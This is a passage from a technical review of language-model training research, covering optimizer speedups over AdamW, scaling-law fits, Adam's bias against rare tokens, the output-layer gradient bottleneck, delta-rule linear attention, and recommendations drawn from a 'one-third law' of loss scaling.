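The main doubt about ADANA concerns batch size. Nearly all the runs used batches of 65,536 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours any method that averages over many steps. Wen and colleagues suspect this explains why another benchmark ranked such methods above Muon, an optimizer that did better in their tests. In preliminary runs with batches eight times as large, ADANA did badly on small models but improved as the models grew and eventually outperformed Muon.

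Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, the main competitors to AdamW, transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, whereas AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately. Studies disagree about how much compute these optimizers save.

| Change and study | Parameters | Speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| ADANA, Ferbach and colleagues | 45 million to 2.6 billion | Rises with size, up to 1.4 times |
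| Decaying weight decay, Ferbach and colleagues | 45 million to 2.6 billion | About 1.1 times |
| Muon and SOAP, Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | Falls from 1.3 to 1.1 times |
| Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | About 1.4 times at every size |

The last row comes from *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extended μP's learning-rate rules to matrix-preconditioned optimizers and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Without these rules, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew. The theory of very wide networks therefore seems to have preserved a saving that came from the optimizers themselves.

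The disagreement with Wen and colleagues remains, although the amounts of training data differed. The 1.1 times speedup in the table is for a model trained on eight times the usual amount, while Qiu and colleagues used the compute-optimal amount. Speedups are also hard to measure. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute, so a slightly mistuned baseline can create or hide the whole speedup.

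It is also unclear whether any optimizer improves the exponent. A better exponent would make the speedup grow with the length of training, as the momentum theory predicts, whereas a lower coefficient gives only a constant speedup. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate law to each of five optimizers, using more than 250 training runs. The data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon. This is weak evidence for AdamW, because the fitted floors also differed, at 2.11 and 1.90, and leaving out a single run could shift the coefficients and exponents together while barely changing the predicted curve.

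Volkova and colleagues therefore gave all the optimizers the same exponents and fitted a separate data efficiency and parameter efficiency for each, which made the fits much more stable. This is a sensible way to compare optimizers, but because it assumes shared exponents, it can't test whether ADANA or any other method has a better exponent.

### Rare words and the choice of optimizer

Other solved models explain why Adam beats gradient descent on text. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts each word from the previous one, with one weight for every pair of words. The model is trained with squared error on data where the k-th most common word appears with frequency proportional to 1/k, roughly as in real text.

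With a suitable learning rate, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the weights for the k-th most common word by 1 − 1/k. After 1,000 steps, practically no error remains for the 100th word, but 90% remains for the 10,000th. The number of steps needed for an accurate solution therefore grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. Kunstner and Bach also analyze sign descent, as a stand-in for Adam. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, regardless of gradient size, and the number of steps grows only as the square root of the vocabulary size, so quadrupling the vocabulary doubles the steps. The predictions were close to the measured curves for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from web text.

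At common vocabulary sizes, the estimated speedup is about 100 times, but over a method that language model developers had already abandoned. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) extends the analysis to a model with a softmax, in which the tokens' probabilities depend on one another.

Word frequencies can't be the whole explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a GPT-style model on the human genome with a vocabulary of five tokens, which were about equally common. Adam still reached a lower loss than SGD. They also replaced the softmax attention in a language model of 50 million parameters with convolutions. SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's with attention and 10% higher without it. Across language, images, genomes and graphs, larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam,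 and in some settings SGD won at small batch sizes.

Adam's treatment of rare tokens may also make a model underestimate how common they are. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) solved a model that learns only token frequencies and is trained with RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. When a rare token appears, its logit gets a large upward gradient, but the same gradient increases the divisor, so the upward update is small. Until the token appears again, every step lowers its logit a little, and these downward steps get larger as the divisor shrinks.

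If the token appears once every N steps, training settles at a probability below the true frequency. For large N their ratio is

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = N(1 − β₂).

Here β₂ controls how long the optimizer remembers past gradients (this κ is unrelated to the one in ADANA). With β₂ = 0.95, a token that appears every 20 steps ends up with 77% of its true probability, and one that appears every 100 steps ends up with 22%. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

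In simulations where tokens arrived at random, the bias was worse. Tokens with κ near 5 typically ended up with about 3% of their true probability. Two existing variants of Adam avoid the bias in this model. AMSGrad never lets the divisor shrink, and Coupled Adam uses the same divisor for all tokens. In a small artificial language with 2,048 tokens, the optimizers with the bias fitted the true distribution less well than those without it.

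Large batches probably make the bias unimportant for most tokens. With a million tokens per batch and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than 1 in 20 million. If frequencies fall as 1/k, even the rarest token in a vocabulary of 50,000 appears about once every 570,000 tokens. The bias may still matter for weights that are relevant only in unusual contexts, which the frequency model leaves out. Kunstner and Bach's model has no such bias because every step uses all the data and so includes every word. Both results fit the finding that Adam does better with large batches, although neither explains that finding for five equally common tokens.

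### What the output layer does to gradients

Vocabulary size creates another problem, which affects every optimizer. The output layer turns a hidden vector of D numbers into logits for V tokens, where V is usually much larger than D, and the training signal has to pass back through this layer. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that most of the signal is lost in that step.

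Suppose the hidden width is 1 and the three tokens, A, B and C, have output weights of 1, 0 and −1. A hidden value of h then gives the logits h, 0 and −h. At h = 0, every token has a probability of 1/3. If A is correct, the gradient for the logits is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its dot product with the output weights is −1, so training raises h. If B is correct, the gradient is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and the dot product is 0, so the earlier layers receive no gradient even though B has a probability of only 1/3.

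In general, the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to all D columns of the output matrix is lost. Godey and Artzi consider the matrix of logit gradients, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They show that under mild conditions its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is close to V. To first order, one training step can change the logits only by a matrix of rank at most 2D, with D from the output weights and D from the hidden vectors. For a model with width D = 4,096 and a vocabulary of V = 49,152 tokens, that limit is 8,192, about a sixth of the rank needed to follow the logit gradients exactly.

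The rank argument shows that part of the gradient is lost but not how much. To measure this, Godey and Artzi computed which directions the output matrix removes and projected the gradients from 10,000 web documents onto them. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the removed part was 95% to 99% as long as the full gradient.

More of the gradient survives than this figure suggests, because the lengths of perpendicular parts add as squares. When the removed part has 95% of the length, the surviving part still has 31%, and at 99% it has 14%. A gradient pointing in a random direction would lose √(1 − D/V) of its length, where D is the model's width and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. That is 99% for a width of 768 and 50,000 tokens, and 96% for a width of 4,096 and 49,152 tokens. Trained output matrices thus seem to pass on about as much signal as random ones would. Godey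 and Artzi found that relatively few well-chosen directions could carry 50% to 70% of it.

Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly here. With the output weights fixed, no change to the hidden vector could produce the missing changes to the logits, just as no value of h makes B the most likely token in the example. The output weights receive the full gradient. AdamW also rescales gradients, so a shorter gradient doesn't necessarily slow training. Measuring how much the bottleneck impairs training requires an experiment.

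Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters and the same transformer layers, 4,096 wide, but limited the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 reached within 700 million tokens the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after 11 billion, so it trained about 16 times as fast. But nobody builds language models with an output rank of 32, and such a low rank also restricts the distributions a model can represent. In a more realistic comparison, raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 increased the average benchmark score by 0.55 points, which suggests that the limit on rank does modest harm at the widths of current models.

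They also tried a language in which each text repeats a single symbol. A transformer with a width of 576 can represent this rule for any vocabulary, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn the rule at any learning rate they tried. The gradient bottleneck may be the reason, but so may the smaller number of examples per symbol. Every model was trained on 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and 300 times in the largest. A test with equal exposure per symbol would separate the two effects.

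No compute saving has been reported yet. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the output matrix towards orthogonality, penalising updates that deviated from the full logit gradient, and sending the error back through a different matrix. All three slowed training. Output layers that combine several softmaxes don't remove the limit either, because the gradient must still fit into the hidden vector's D dimensions.

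This bottleneck is compatible with the view that attention limits the late stages of training. In OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, the share of the gradient lost stayed nearly constant during training. If losing this share of the gradient slows every stage by the same factor, it raises the coefficient of the power law without changing the exponent, which is what the attention theory of Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore concerns. Their experiment with squared error removed the output softmax but kept the narrow output matrix, so it isn't evidence against Godey and Artzi's explanation. Training the same student with output matrices of several ranks would show whether the slow tail depends on that matrix.

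### Attention that learns sooner or costs less

Softmax can slow the learning of attention both early and late in training. If a token has a share s of a head's attention, that share changes at a rate of s(1 − s) as the token's score rises. The rate is 0.25 when s = 0.5, but only 0.002 when attention is spread evenly over 512 tokens, and 0.001 when the token already has 99.9% of the attention. A head therefore learns slowly when it spreads its attention evenly over many tokens or puts nearly all of it on the wrong one.

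*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann et al., 2024) traced long training plateaus to this problem. On tasks with an intermediate step, the loss stayed flat for hundreds of passes over the data and then dropped suddenly. Changing the attention softmax shortened the plateau and made models more likely to learn the task. The main evidence came from synthetic tasks, so it supports faster learning of particular skills more than it supports a reduction in the compute needed to train a large model. Zucchet and colleagues later solved a simpler version of such a plateau.

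Another approach removes softmax from most of the attention layers. Linear attention stores the text it has read in a matrix S, to which it adds the product v kᵀ for each token's value v and key k. If two tokens have the same key, of length one, and their values are 2 and 5, looking up that key returns 7. The delta rule first checks what the matrix already returns and stores only a correction:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

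With β = 1, the lookup now returns 5, the latest value. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|Sk − v|², with β as the learning rate. So the layer performs online regression on the text, much as linear-attention theories describe for examples in a prompt.

Moonshot AI used a refined version in Kimi Linear, a 2025 model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It has three delta-rule layers for every layer of full attention. Only the full-attention layers store keys and values for every earlier token, which cuts the memory used for them by up to 75%. The developers report generation up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Training improved much less, with about 1.16 times the compute efficiency of full attention.

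Theory deserves only part of the credit for linear attention with the delta rule. The rule dates from 1960, long before the solved models of in-context learning, and engineers added it to linear attention to fix overwritten memories. The regression view explains why it works and suggests variants, such as a different error function or a better optimizer for the memory. The solved models didn't predict that using three delta-rule layers for every softmax layer would match full attention; experiments established that.

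### Advice from the one-third law

Liu and colleagues end their paper on the one-third law with several training recommendations that they did not test on language models. One is to avoid strong weight decay, because it keeps the logits small.

The evidence for this is mixed at best. The loss in their own toy model could follow the one-third law with weight decay too. Some weight decay is essential, according to both Wen and colleagues and another large benchmark. The schedule that made AdamW about 10% more efficient lowers weight decay over time but doesn't reduce the total. If T is the number of training steps, the decay at step t is proportional to 1/(T/10 + t), while the constant version used 1/T. The decaying version starts ten times as strong, stays stronger for the first 90% of training, and ends only 9% weaker. This result favours applying most of the weight decay early rather than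 reducing it overall.

Liu and colleagues also hope for optimizers that rotate weights better. If the weights reached the right direction early, engineers could stop training and raise the coldness by hand. This would work perfectly in the aligned-student model, but it is less promising for the output layer of a real model. Pythia's output coldness had already levelled off while its loss was still falling, which suggests that the model lacked something other than larger logits.

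Muon may speed up rotation, since its updates are about equally strong in all the directions of a weight matrix, including those with small gradients. Its speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times doesn't show whether faster rotation is the cause. Testing this would take little compute: train the teacher-student model with Muon and record the angle between student and teacher separately from the coldness. If Muon only lowers the coefficient in that model, the one-third law would still hold with a different optimizer.

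The most ambitious proposal is to organise the output as a hierarchy of tokens, so that the model never produces a distribution over the whole vocabulary. For example, it might first choose one of 224 groups and then one of the 224 tokens in that group, which covers about 50,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could take the model out of the slow regime.

The theory gives a reason to doubt that splitting each prediction into two smaller choices would help. The entropy of text, at most about 1.69 by their estimate, is 16% of the maximum for 50,000 tokens. If the two choices share it equally, each has an entropy of about 0.85, which is also 16% of the maximum for 224 options, so both distributions are as concentrated for their size as the original. Even a hierarchy of yes-or-no choices could follow the one-third law, which already holds for two classes when near-ties are common.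 To avoid this, the hierarchy would have to reduce the number of near-ties, perhaps by grouping tokens so that similarly likely ones are rarely compared. Gradients would still have to be compressed to fit into the hidden vector.

In their later paper, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore apply similar reasoning to attention. Language often requires only a small part of the context, so they suggest building in assumptions about where to attend, which would let attention work without becoming so sharp. They also consider that intelligence may inevitably require selecting a few relevant items from many, in which case the slow law would be unavoidable too.

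Existing architectures offer a partial test. Gated attention means heads no longer need to concentrate on a sink token, and Kimi Linear uses softmax attention in only a quarter of its layers. According to the theory, a few sharp softmaxes are enough to keep the exponent at 1/3, so these models should mainly have a lower coefficient. A model with no softmax in its attention layers would be more informative. If its loss still followed the one-third law after its output coldness had levelled off, sharp attention could not be the general cause. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues have already trained language models with convolutions in place of attention, so the experiment mainly requires training for longer, saving checkpoints and measuring the coldness.
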